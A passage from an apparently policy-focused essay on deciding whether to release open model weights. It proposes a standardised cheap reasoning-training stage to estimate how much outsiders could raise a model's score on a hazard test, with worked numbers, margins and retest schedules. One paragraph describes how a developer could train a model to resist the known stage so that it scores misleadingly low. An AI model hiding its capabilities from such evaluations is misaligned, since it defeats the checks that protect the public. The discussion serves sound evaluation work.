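| Comparison | 57 − 55 = 2 above the rival | Publish | A gain of less than 7 for the rival from the same treatment |

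The reasoning stage and the safety margin both give 45 here, but only the stage measures this particular model's gain. If the true gain had been 22 points, the trial would have shown 52 and stopped the release, while the margin would still have given 45. A larger margin of 22 would have stopped that release too, but it would also stop every other model that scores 30, although three out of four such models would stay below 50 after the stage.

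The score also depends partly on chance. If the test has 200 independent questions, a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, so the true figure could be as high as 52%. A developer that decides by the upper end of that range would withhold the weights, but a longer test would narrow the range and might lead the developer to release them. The 2-point lead over the rival is also too small to distinguish from chance.

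The most important disagreement is between the worst case and the comparison. The rival can already reach 55, above the threshold, so the dangerous ability is available whatever the developer does. If attackers know about the rival and can run it as easily, withholding the new model protects few people, though it would still keep the best available score from rising to 57 and becoming the baseline for the next release. If the rival needs a room full of processors and the new model runs on one, withholding the new model might keep many more people from getting the ability.

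The example also shows when a developer can skip the trial. With possible gains of 8 to 22 points, a base model that scores below 28 will stay under the threshold, and one that scores 42 or more will reach it. The trial can affect the decision only for models in between. But to skip it, a developer needs a reliable range of gains on the hazard test itself. Published results for mathematics can't supply that range, and nobody has measured it for laboratory troubleshooting.

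### Specifying a standard stage

If evaluators agreed on a standard reasoning stage, developers could compare their results, and small developers would not have to design their own experiments. No single version could represent every outsider, so the standard would be a realistic minimum, based on what someone with modest skill and money could achieve with public materials.

- **The teacher.** An open-weight model is the better choice, because evaluators can keep a copy and a provider can't change it. Two teachers would be safer than one, since a model's own test scores don't reliably predict how well it teaches.
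- **The data.** The simplest option is a fixed set of traces on mathematics and other harmless subjects, with a larger set for small models, which seem to need more examples. A second set of the same size from ordinary biology would help show whether the gain depends on the subject.
- **The budget.** A limit in processor-hours is steadier than one in dollars, because rental prices move. A limit of 200 H100-hours, for example, would cover the final runs of both s1 and Sky-T1 and cost about 590 dollars at the November 2026 price.
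- **The test conditions.** Evaluators should remove refusals first, allow long answers, and give every model the same tools and number of attempts. Otherwise a score may change because of the settings.
- **The retest date.** The published result should carry the version of the stage and the date on which someone will repeat the test.

Evaluators should also run the reasoning stage on a reference model whose usual gain from it they know. Reasoning training can fail for reasons unrelated to the base model, and a failed run makes a hazardous model look safe. If the reference model gains far less than usual, evaluators should fix the procedure before they trust the result for the model they are judging.

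A standard stage will go out of date as better teachers appear. One based on s1's original teacher, for instance, would have missed the gain from a newer teacher on the first AIME exam of 2025. Cheaper training methods will also make the stage outdated, because they let outsiders do more on the same budget.

Developers could also make the standard less informative by preparing for it. Some already mix reasoning examples into pretraining, and if these include the standard traces, the stage will add little because the released model has already learned from them. This is harmless if the final score is accurate, but the score would be misleading if a developer trained its model to resist the known stage while other traces still worked. Evaluators could guard against this by keeping part of the data private and changing it from time to time.

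Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because the goods people buy change and a fixed shopping basket becomes less representative. They update the basket and calculate inflation with both the old and new baskets for a while, so that the figures remain comparable. Evaluators could update the reasoning stage in the same way, testing the reference model with both the old and new versions each time. They might do this every six months, or sooner if a new teacher substantially raises the reference model's score.

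Regular retests would also show how quickly the gain from the reasoning stage is growing. Davidson and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of improvement from such methods over time, partly to help design safety buffers.

The two approaches work better together, because the stage measures what outsiders can do now and the margin only has to cover what they might learn to do later. Suppose the standard stage added 12 points to the reference model last year and 15 this year. If the gain keeps growing by 3 points a year, a developer that wants its decision to hold for two years needs a margin of 6 points. The model in the worked example scored 45 after the stage, so the margin would bring it to 51, and the developer would withhold the weights.
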